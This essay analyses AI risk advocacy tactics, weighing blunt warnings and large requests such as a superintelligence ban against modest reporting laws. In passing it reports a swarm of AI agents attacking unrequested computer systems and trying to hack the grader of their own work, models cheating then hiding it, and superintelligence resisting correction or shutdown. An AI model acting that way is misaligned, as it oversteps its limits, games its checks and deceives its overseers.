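# Asking for more or asking for less in AI risk advocacy

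## What advocates ask for, and what it means to ask for less

AI risk advocacy tries to persuade governments, companies and the public to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, campaigners and lobbyists do most of it, though some AI executives also take part. Many of these advocates agree that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, but they disagree about what to say to lawmakers. Some would describe the danger as they see it and ask for measures strong enough to address it. Others would ask for what a lawmaker can deliver this year, and still others want bold and moderate organisations to work side by side.

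The fear of extinction starts from how developers make AI. They train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced. People can fix wrong aims while they can still correct the model or switch it off. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks, might be able to stop them, and its aims might be incompatible with human survival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for thinking that the danger has grown. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and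 the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader of their own work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries about a swarm that is just as misaligned and much more capable.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that protesters took that warning to Downing Street in September 2026. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica describes his own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as "on the low side".

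The best-known public warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show people who held it how many others did too.

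### Danger, goal and request

The signatories of the one-sentence 2023 statement described a danger without naming a policy or asking any official to act. Their statement is a useful place to start because most advocacy combines the warning with other things, and arguments about "watering down the message" tend not to distinguish between them.

The statement of the danger is what an advocate says about how bad and how likely the risk is. The goal is the policy the advocate thinks would be enough, such as an international ban on superintelligence. The request, or "ask", is what the advocate wants a particular person to do now, such as sign a letter, vote for a bill, or raise the matter with a minister. An advocate can present any of these in full or reduce it without changing the others.

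When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He asked for less than the ban without playing down the danger. Because the goal behind a public request is often not public, an outsider cannot tell from this whether Steinhauser thinks something short of that ban would be enough, or wants the ban and thinks it unwise to ask for it.

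A rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office a month later had the opposite combination. The organisers demanded a halt to AI development, but the placards that KQED described in *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) were about unelected technology companies and the water that data centres use, so a passer-by would have seen a very large request without the extinction argument. The protesters weren't necessarily hiding anything, since many people do care more about water than about superintelligence.

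The size of a request also depends on who receives it. A mayor cannot ban superintelligence, so an advocate who asks a mayor for a public letter may be asking for everything a mayor can usefully give. An advocate is asking for less when the request falls short of what they would ask for if they were sure the person would agree.

### One meeting, four ways

Suppose an advocate thinks that if companies build superintelligence with present methods, there is a one-in-five chance it would kill everyone, and that only an international ban would be enough. She has twenty minutes with a member of Congress, and the sponsors of two bills are looking for co-sponsors. One bill would ban superintelligence in the United States and commit the government to seek a treaty. The other would require AI companies to report their safety test results to a federal agency.

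She might state the danger bluntly and make the large request, giving him the one-in-five figure, explaining where it comes from and asking him to co-sponsor the ban. Because she has told him both, he can judge whether the remedy fits the problem. He can also easily refuse, and he may not take her next call.

She might be just as blunt but ask only for the reporting bill. He would then wonder how filing test results stops everyone from dying. Unless she explains that it doesn't, and that the bill is a first step toward the ban she wants, he may leave thinking that reporting is enough.

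If she hedges about the danger but makes the large request, the mismatch is reversed. She mentions that "some experts have raised long-term concerns", then asks him to outlaw a technology. She has a reason that would justify the ban, but she hasn't told him what it is.

The meeting probably goes most smoothly when the advocate describes the danger in hedged terms and makes a small request. She tells the legislator that AI raises emerging risks and that reporting would help the government keep up, and he agrees to co-sponsor. She has gained a vote and a friendly office to come back to, but he has learned nothing about superintelligence.

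Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the California bill SB 1047 went roughly this way. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he says the bill more or less required annual safety reports, and recalls advising its drafters to be far more explicit about extinction. The governor vetoed the bill. Soares concluded that politicians had seen it as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, while one of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both readings, so it doesn't show which of the four meetings an advocate should choose.

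Bluntness here refers to what an advocate says rather than her tone. She can give the one-in-five figure quietly, say how uncertain she is, and still be blunt. Soares makes the same distinction in a footnote, where he grants that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash.

### Hedging, calibrating down and bidding high

Hedging means presenting the danger as smaller or less certain than the advocate believes it is. An advocate who is unsure and says so is not hedging in this sense. Calibrating down means reducing the goal or the request to what seems achievable. The two are easy to confuse because people often do both at once, but an advocate who warns of extinction and asks for a reporting law has calibrated down without hedging.

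In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described a case of calibrating down. He wrote that the transparency rules he had asked for earlier were not enough, but that they had felt like all that was possible. His coolness towards a pause in 2023 was not calibrating down, because he wanted less to begin with. In September, he argued that the AI models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so extra time would have helped little. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though only its infeasibility is a reason to calibrate down.

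Calibrating a request down to what seems politically achievable depends on a forecast, and political forecasts can become outdated. In September 2026, an Associated Press report published by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, "slow it down"’* (2026) said the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Six weeks later, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January, though a bill would still face a president who has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). An advocate who scaled back a request because of the outlook in September would want to reconsider it.

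A large request can also be a bluff, or an inflated opening bid, in which the advocate asks for more than she wants so that the other side can bargain her down. An honest large request may look identical on paper, but the advocate making it would be delighted if the lawmaker agreed at once, whereas a bluffer would be stuck with more than she wanted.

Advocates can sincerely ask for something they don't expect to get. The activist Sean McElwee campaigned to abolish ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. In an interview for On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, he agreed that he asks for things he does not expect to get soon, so that less radical demands seem easier to accept. Once abolition became mainstream, he said, he would demand reparations for detainees, and after that "something even more left wing". This is a bargaining strategy, but McElwee never said he would be sorry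 to get what he asked for. Similarly, someone may sincerely ask for a worldwide ban on superintelligence while thinking it unlikely this decade.

McElwee called this moving the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians think they can support without serious harm to themselves. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank. The Center's example is the prohibition of alcohol, which was once federal law but which virtually no politician would endorse now. The Center says a brave politician occasionally moves the window, but it usually moves because public values slowly change. Joseph Lehman, the Center's president, told On the Media that the window is "not a negotiating technique". The concept doesn't imply that an extreme demand will make a moderate one look reasonable, which would need separate evidence.

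AI advocates use the term "Overton window" a little loosely. The organisers of the 2023 warning, announcing it in *Statement on AI Extinction*, hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window". They meant the range of things a serious person can say aloud, which can widen without changing the range of acceptable laws.

### The policies on offer

The main proposals run from weak to strong roughly as follows, each with someone who was asking for it in late 2026.

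1. Company reporting. Developers must assess the risks of their models and disclose what they find. Risk assessment requirements are the first of the five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November.
2. Outside audits. Independent examiners check what the companies report. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue for limits on AI development that outsiders can verify and audit.
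3. Licensing. A company needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. The petition in WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) would make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before they build or release them.
4. A pause. Development of more capable AI stops, for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition. "Freeze AI Now" was the demand behind Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which brought out activists in 50 US cities and campuses on 20 October.
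5. A ban on superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition, covering every company and every country.

Few advocates' proposals fit a single rung of the ladder. WeMove Europe's petition also calls for a temporary pause. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt but proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and has suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. These positions put him somewhere between licensing and a pause.

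A demand can also look stronger than it is. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation in general, asks what a pause on recursive self-improvement would forbid, and whether it would cover a programmer who uses an AI coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline. Until someone drafts a definition that a regulator can enforce, a ban may restrict companies less than a well-written audit law.

### What "more" could mean

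Advocates on every side claim that their approach achieves more, but they often mean different things by "more." They could mean that a lawmaker agrees or signs on during a meeting, that the resulting law is stronger, or that the risk of catastrophe falls, which is the goal they all say they have. Agreement can be seen within the hour and law within a few years. Nobody can observe the risk directly, so claims about it always depend on an argument about what a law would do.

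Agreement with advocates often does not lead to legislation. Soares reported in 2025 that members of Congress had praised his book on AI extinction in private, but that none would yet endorse it in public. ControlAI's figures for its US work, which include more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, measure how many people the campaign has reached.

A strong law may do little about the risk. A moratorium on new data centres would be a drastic intervention in the economy, but ControlAI refuses to support one because it believes the measure would not address the danger of extinction. The group thinks a remedy has to stop everyone, including foreign governments. Amodei accepts part of this premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he would slow development down but continue it.

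Comparing requests by their chance of becoming law can give a different ranking from comparing them by expected benefit. The expected benefit is the chance that a request becomes law multiplied by how much the law would reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting law has a 60% chance of passing and would lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, while a ban has a 2% chance and would lower it by 10 points. The reporting law is 30 times as likely to pass, but its expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 points, and the ban's is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. If the ban's chance were 1% instead, its expected benefit would be 0.10 points, less than the reporting law's, and no one can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance in politics. The calculation also leaves out how this year's request affects the next one. Much of the disagreement is about whether a modest law makes a ban easier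 to win later or lets Congress feel that it has dealt with the problem.

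## The case for stating the full danger and asking for what would be enough

Advocates who favour the large request think that a modest law often makes a sufficient one harder to win. Soares argued this in his 2025 essay for MIRI. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who helped found the AI company Conjecture, had put it more harshly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They kept meeting people who thought it would be great if companies stopped trying to build AI as capable as a human, but who saw no chance of it. These people argued for something feasible instead, and kept quiet about the halt in case it made them look extreme.

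An adviser who follows this reasoning keeps the official friendly and may get him to sign something. She can see those gains, but not what he concludes about the danger from the size of her request, or how her silence affects the next advocate he meets.

### Shame and confidence

Soares thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude. If an advocate mentions extinction to an official with a nervous laugh, she signals that the belief is embarrassing, and he treats it that way. He is more likely to take it seriously if she raises it as she would a failing dam. Soares adds that she has no reason to sound like a crank, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have voiced the same worry. She can ask a dismissive official what he knows that they don't.

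If this is right, many advocates have drawn the wrong lesson from experience. Someone who mumbled about superintelligence to a few congressional aides and got blank looks has learned how aides react to a hesitant warning, but not how they would react to a confident one. In the discussion below the essay, Soares suggests that people also mistake their own discomfort at contradicting a consensus for evidence that the listener would react badly. But this explanation can excuse any failure, because defenders of a blunt warning can always say that the speaker wasn't confident enough.

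Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed but objected to acting as though the danger were obvious. Listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they won't feel free to say why they disagree. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept (AI is a huge deal) and which are harder (an AI might want to take what people have). Soares replied that nobody should fake certainty. He had in mind advocates who, when an official asks how bad things look, waver between a 25% and a 90% chance of catastrophe and forget to say that either would be a reckless risk to take. Shlegeris said he knew nobody who held back for that reason.

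Shlegeris and Soares were partly addressing different questions, because Soares's advice concerns content rather than tone. As an example of plain speaking, Shlegeris said that people he knew would happily call it ridiculous that AI companies face no constraints that might help mitigate extreme risks. Soares thought even that was timid. He wrote that if a car is hurtling towards a cliff, one shouts "STOP" rather than suggesting a talk about "gravity risks". A phrase like "help mitigate extreme risks" can refer to a tiny danger or a large one, so a speaker can say it firmly and still leave an official unaware that she thinks AI is the most likely cause of his death.

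Soares is equally critical of the popular hedge that even a very small chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. Another commenter had warned that people hear such arguments all the time and have learned to ignore them. Someone who privately thinks the chance is large gives up her strongest point by arguing this way, and also sounds like a swindler.

### What a small request tells an official

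A mild request can also discredit the warning that comes with it. Soares asks why people who really believed that AI was going to kill everyone would propose annual reports. He calls this mismatch "fishy" and thinks listeners often notice it.

A little probability shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an official meets an advocate who warns of extinction, and before he hears her request he thinks there is a 20% chance that she believes what she says. Otherwise she might be lobbying for a large AI company, or she might have found that talk of extinction gets attention. She then asks for annual safety reports. The official assumes that a believer would ask for so little with probability 0.2, and a non-believer with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is a believer is now

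(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 0.06.

Of every 100 such advocates, 20 believe the warning. Four of those 20 ask for reports, as do 64 of the 80 who don't believe it. The advocate who asked the official for reports is therefore one of 68 people, only 4 of whom believe the warning. If she had asked for a ban, she would have been one of the other 32, 16 of whom believe it, and his estimate of the chance that she believes it would have risen to 50%.

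These results depend heavily on what the official expects a believer to do. Politicians ask for less than they want all the time, and may assume that everyone else does too. If he thinks a believer would moderate her request with probability 0.7, then 14 believers ask for reports alongside the same 64 non-believers, and his estimate falls only to 14/78, or about 18%. A request for a ban would also raise his estimate less, to 27% rather than 50%. So the small request greatly lowers the estimate of an official who takes requests at face value, but hardly affects the estimate of one who is used to bargaining, as a career legislator seems more likely to be.

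The advocate could also explain why she is asking for so little. Soares gives a script for this in a footnote, in which the speaker tells a senator plainly what she believes, offers to go through the reasons, and proposes working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. A believer might well say that and then ask for reports, so the request would no longer count against her. Soares's script leaves room for a small request, and the calculation is an argument against making one without explanation.

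Many advocates go further than asking for less and change the subject to deepfakes or terrorists who use chatbots. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that this goes wrong for a similar reason. Someone who thinks an issue is secondary tends to make arguments about it that don't quite add up, and listeners decide the speaker is either confused or hiding something.

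A former organiser at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, commented under Soares's essay that campaigning on issues other than extinction had also failed to win recruits. The organiser had expected people who joined for other reasons to care about extinction later, much as people who go vegan for the climate often come to care about animals. PauseAI got its material shared in a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody took it up. Its media campaigns on copyright also got little attention. The organiser now wants the group to lead with extinction in everything it does. But PauseAI never tried an extinction appeal on the artists, who might have ignored that too.

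Some advocates argue that moral language, as well as the size of the request, should match the stated danger. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who commented on the essay, argued that people who accuse AI companies of endangering everyone's children but won't call the developers evil seem insincere. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that such talk did not make him want to deal with people who held that view. Miller may be right that ordinary listeners expect moral outrage from someone warning of a threat to children. But a slowdown would need the cooperation of people including Barak, and a warning that the public finds more credible for its outrage can lose credibility with him.

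### When officials supply their own reason

An official who never hears the real reason for a proposal will probably assume a different one. Soares believes this happened with AI regulation in the United States. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put the country behind China, and J.D. Vance saying that it would "entrench the tech incumbents". Both were treating AI as an ordinary young industry, in which big firms like rules that small firms can't afford, and neither was disputing that AI might kill everyone. When an interviewer later asked Vance whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends found that answer discouraging, but Soares took it as progress because Vance was at last talking about the right problem.

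Stating the danger openly hasn't ended the suspicion about incumbents, however. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of AI companies were publicly warning of catastrophe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, found that the most popular cynical explanation for their warnings was still regulatory capture, in which a few well-connected companies get everyone else banned. He thinks this theory is plainly false, partly because academics with no company ties are just as worried. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found critics making the same accusation against former employees and independent groups, and winning over several politicians. He blames industry insiders for much of this. If he is right, some officials hear a false explanation because insiders spread it, and advocates can only partly counter that by being candid.

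In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, Mikhail Samin (2023) worried more about what happens after such a law passes. Suppose advocates persuade a government to regulate jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards, and models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The companies spend heavily, solve both problems and comply with the law. They then keep building more capable models until one pursues its own aims and kills everyone.

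Before that happens, the advocates would have to get the law changed. Samin says the officials would have to listen again, after the stage at which they wanted advice. They would have to accept that there is a much worse danger, and forgive the advocates for having known about it all along. The advocates would also have to persuade everyone else whose agreement they need, including people who backed the law because they expected to enjoy the economic benefits of AI once the companies had fixed the jailbreaks, and the companies would now oppose them.

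This is the most concrete account of how a small win could block a large one, but it applies only to a law whose sponsors never gave their real reason for it. If the sponsors had said at the start that they were worried about extinction, the officials would have had nothing to forgive. According to two notes on the essay, Samin has since changed his mind, and the essay no longer fully represents his views.

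Samin also warned that careless bluntness could make governments more eager to have powerful AI. A defence ministry told that AI could soon hack anything may conclude that it should get such an AI first. He guessed that intelligence agencies would hear points about capability ten times louder than points about danger, so he proposed explaining loss of control in particular. A government that thinks of AI as a powerful gun will try to keep it away from criminals and will want one for itself. It has much less reason to want an AI that it expects to lose control of.

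### What silence costs other advocates

Officials also judge how seriously to take a proposal by counting who supports it. Leahy and Alfour say people often told them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community didn't want to stop. They were convinced that many in the community did want to stop but wouldn't say so.

Suppose 100 experts advise a minister, and 60 of them privately favour a halt, but only 5 say so. The minister will reasonably think a halt is a fringe idea. So will the other 55, who can each see that speaking up would mean joining a group of 5. If 30 of them spoke up, the next one would be joining a large and respectable faction and would risk much less. Each expert's caution is sensible given everyone else's, but it also gives the others a reason to be cautious. Leahy and Alfour told colleagues who felt stuck in the Overton window that "YOU ARE the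 Overton window".

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or stop if its models become dangerous enough. Many safety researchers loudly endorsed these policies in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that helped develop the idea, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. That label makes a moratorium an extreme by definition, and Leahy and Alfour say people racing to build the technology used this against them.

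They wanted influential people to go first. The Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, would announce that a sane world would stop and that not stopping carried a more than 10% chance of everyone dying. Safety staff at the AI companies would repeat it, followed by the company leaders who agreed, and together they would settle on a plan. ControlAI's organiser in Canada, who writes as Ishual, has tried to start a similar "preference cascade" (*You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, 2026).

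Leahy and Alfour admit in their essay that whoever speaks early will be worse off in the short term. This is the plan's weak point, because early speakers lose access and influence immediately, while the benefit is spread over everyone who speaks later. They respond largely with moral pressure, calling this kind of silence lying, which is a separate charge from the claim that silence fails.

Their account also assumes that the quiet people agree with them, but some agree only in part or not at all. One of Soares's commenters argued that someone who puts the risk nearer 25% can't honestly say that AI development should just stop, because a movement to stop it could make many possible futures much worse. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. But the commenter agreed that they themselves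 should say more often that they wish nobody were building this technology. This is nearly all that Leahy and Alfour ask for, since they want anyone who thinks a saner world would stop building it to say so publicly.

Speaking up may have become easier since then. Soares complained in mid-2025 that no member of Congress would publicly endorse his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Earlier speakers may have made that easier for Sherman, but AI had also become more capable, which alone could explain the change.

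### When a partial measure buys little

Soares and Samin think measures against the danger achieve very little unless they meet a threshold. If a single company can kill everyone by building superintelligence, good safety reports from all the others won't help. Soares and Yudkowsky add that there may be no time to start with familiar issues and work up to the real one, because in 2025 the heads of AI companies were saying that AI might outperform human AI researchers within one to four years.

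The invented figures used earlier put a reporting law and a ban close together, but someone who believes in a threshold would choose more lopsided figures. Suppose a reporting law has a 60% chance of passing and would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, while a ban has a 5% chance and would cut it by 30 points. The expected reduction is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points for the reporting law and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points for the ban. The ban stays ahead until its chance of passing falls to 0.6 / 30 = 2%.

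In that comparison, asking for the ban means giving up the reporting law. But an advocate who fails to get the ban might still be able to seek the reporting law afterward. How much she should worry about failing depends on how the failure would affect the reporting law's chances.

| If the ban fails, the reporting law | Ask for the ban first | Ask only for reporting | Chance at which the ban breaks even |
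|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its 60% chance | 2.07 points | 0.60 points | any chance above zero is enough |
| drops to a 30% chance | 1.79 points | 0.60 points | about 1% |
| has no chance | 1.50 points | 0.60 points | 2% |
| has no chance, and two similar laws die with it | 1.50 points | 1.80 points | 6% |

The original comparison already assumed that a failed ban destroys the reporting law, so only wider damage can overturn the result. If the advocate also loses two other laws of the same value, her 5% chance is no longer enough. A failed ban might even raise the risk, for instance by turning a whole party against AI regulation. If the reporting law is lost as well, a backlash that adds about 0.95 points to the risk cancels the ban's advantage. Soares thinks small requests can backfire too, and suspects that SB 1047 helped to harden Cruz and Vance against regulation.

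The figure of 30 points is more doubtful than the 5%. A ban can't remove more risk than there is, so the figure only works for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% or more. The advocate from the earlier example puts it at one in five, so a ban could remove at most 20 points, which raises the break-even chance to 3%. For someone who puts it at one in ten, the break-even chance is 6%, which is above the 5%, so the reporting law is the better choice. Much of the disagreement over tactics may therefore come from disagreement about the size of the danger, and advice that is right for Soares could be wrong for a colleague who is very worried but puts the risk lower.

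A commenter on Samin's essay used the same kind of arithmetic to defend the modest approach. The commenter gave an 80% chance to a slow takeoff, in which AI moves past human ability gradually enough for governments to react, and a 20% chance to a fast one. Moderate regulation might have a 50% chance of working if takeoff is slow and none if it is fast, which makes 40% overall. A drastic strategy with a 5% chance of working in either case would be better only if the chance of a slow takeoff were below 10%.

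None of these calculations includes the harm done by a ban that succeeds and turns out to have been unnecessary. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of over-regulation are "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She thinks badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident, which is the less harmful kind of mistake. She also thinks there is little risk that humanity would stop and then not restart for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case he can never get warm again, though she allows that she may be missing something. She doesn't share the fear, common among people around her, that involving the public would be very dangerous.

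Grace's argument is persuasive about a worldwide halt that works, but it applies less to halts that work badly. A ban that bound only some countries could give the others the lead, which is Amodei's reason for not wanting to stop. And if Samin was right in 2023, a misdirected law can use up the political will that a better law would have needed, which is much worse than accidental slowing.

### The dinner and the endorsements

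Soares offers some evidence that officials are readier to hear all this than advocates assume. In late 2024 he had dinner with an unnamed elected official and urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that recursive self-improvement would lead to a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", and thought it could start in as little as three years.

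The dinner shows that the concerned guests had badly misjudged the official. It isn't evidence that bluntness persuades anyone, because he already held this view when he sat down. Soares says the guests were surprised and have been blunter at later meetings, which seems to him to have had good effects. He also reports a sceptical reading he sometimes hears, that politicians are probably just saying what they know their supporters want to hear. The official did have some reason to sound worried, since he was dining with people who worry about AI.

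His other evidence is the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is as blunt about the danger as its title. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Nearly everyone the two men reached through a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, reacted well, and most endorsed the book.

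Soares acknowledges that famous strangers mostly didn't answer his emails. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, the people advocates most need to persuade. The authors tried to keep a table of everyone they had approached but gave up. The five out of seven therefore comes from the group that responded best to a cold approach. Even if the seven had been a random sample, a result of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 96%.

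The book's endorsements are decent evidence that serious people will put their names to a blunt statement of the danger, but they are weak evidence of how the same people would receive the request for a ban. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, thought the book made "a compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity, and he called for collective action by governments. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that the issue demands attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was leading towards human extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. The Soares and Yudkowsky website prints these and several similar endorsements, none of which includes a call for a ban.

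Shlegeris took the dinner as evidence about which beliefs people respond well to, rather than about how to express them. He also thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were surprising, but added that the success of courage in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

Soares replied that he had been meeting congressional staff since the summer of 2023, and that their response was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. He added that the dinner took place before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with its models in early 2025. He granted that better AI had played some part, but thought that stories of models cheating and then hiding it, along with two years of blunt briefings, had mattered at least as much. He also claimed less than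 his critics supposed about whether a blunter SB 1047 could have passed. He remembers expecting his version to be less likely to become law but better for the conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight.

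## The case for asking for what can pass

Advocates who favour modest requests count a failed bill as a real loss even if it improves the conversation, because it leaves the law as it was. A legislator who votes no has also gone on record against the idea, and the companies that beat one bill know how to beat the next. Many of these advocates fear superintelligence as much as Soares does, but they disagree with him about how an official responds to a demand he cannot meet.

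The modest camp also thinks the Overton window is a misleading metaphor. A bold demand can make an advocate look foolish, along with her allies and every milder version of her idea, but people who think in terms of a window expect it to do some good or, at worst, nothing. The modest camp prefers the metaphor of a ratchet, because each small law is hard to undo and makes the step to the next one shorter.

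### What a large request costs

Large requests are harder to get right. An advocate who wants to add AI developers to an existing reporting law needs to know one statute and perhaps one committee. If she wants a new agency to license the training of powerful models, she has to say who would run it, how it would be funded, which committees would have to agree, and what counts as training. A legislative aide may know the answers better than she does. Defenders of large requests reply that officials mind ignorance far more than ambition. That is probably true, but a more ambitious request requires her to know more, which is easier for an organisation with its own lawyers than for a volunteer with one meeting.

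A rejected request also makes its advocates less credible. Officials are busy, so they judge a proposal partly by whether its supporters seemed sensible last time. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Opponents shortened this to "bombing data centres" and used it against people who had asked for much less. Some listeners may have found the milder proposals more reasonable by comparison, but advocates can't control which reaction they get.

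Large requests also provoke opposition. The policy writer Anton Leicht made this argument in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* in February 2025, when governments were turning away from AI safety. He thought advocates had done well in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted to be briefed. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates several times and later founded a national AI safety institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI. They could also easily look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

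Leicht saw three ways to get a law passed without that early advantage. Voters can demand it, but people who endorsed AI safety rules in polls did not rank the issue among their priorities. A party can adopt it, but AI safety was, in his words, "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" without being important enough for Democrats to enact it. The third way was "Secret Congress", a nickname for deals the two parties make on subjects too dull for the news. A proposal can pass like this only if it requires very little of either party. If it requires more, one of them will publicize it, call it the other side's project and campaign against it.

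Some advocates hoped to reduce political resistance by renaming AI safety "AI security". Leicht thought this would fool nobody, because congressional staff would recognise the former head of AI safety if he returned as head of AI security and asked for the same limits on openly released models. He wrote that "bipartisan fit has to be bought", meaning that advocates would have to give up some of their proposals.

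Part of this diagnosis is out of date. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that calls for new restrictions were growing as power in Washington was about to shift. Democrats such as Casar are now campaigning on the issue. But Leicht's point about cost still applies to any bill that needs votes from both parties.

A more serious objection is that moderation may not placate anyone. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the modest approach to Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Germany. It asks whether the industry would let any worthwhile AI safety law pass, given that even SB 1047 provoked such fierce opposition. If opposition is equally strong whatever advocates ask for, they may as well ask for more. But elected officials also decide what passes. SB 1047 got through California's legislature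 before the governor vetoed it, and a narrower successor, SB 53, became law the following year. This suggests that the size of the request made some difference to officials, even if it made little difference to the industry's lobbyists.

Leicht also warned advocates against what he called politically poisoned wins, such as broad state AI bills and alliances with environmentalists who oppose data centres. If a badly written clause in one of those bills drives a start-up out of business, opponents can blame the safety movement. He thought a Texas law was very unlikely to affect how superintelligence turns out, so he would rather save political capital for a more important fight. He later argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

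There are two different reasons to ask for less. Someone who believes in the ratchet thinks each win brings allies and makes the next one easier, and would accept the Texas law. Leicht thinks advocates use up political capital with each push, and would often pass up a law like that. His advice seems right for laws that would annoy many people and do little to reduce the danger. It is less convincing for a dull reporting rule, which gives opponents little to publicize.

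### What a small law leaves behind

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Advocates who had worked for the order also wanted officials to gain legal authority to collect the information, an office to learn to interpret it, and other departments to come to expect it. Congress could later expand that office more easily than it could create a new one. A campaign that asked only for a ban would not have produced that authority or the office.

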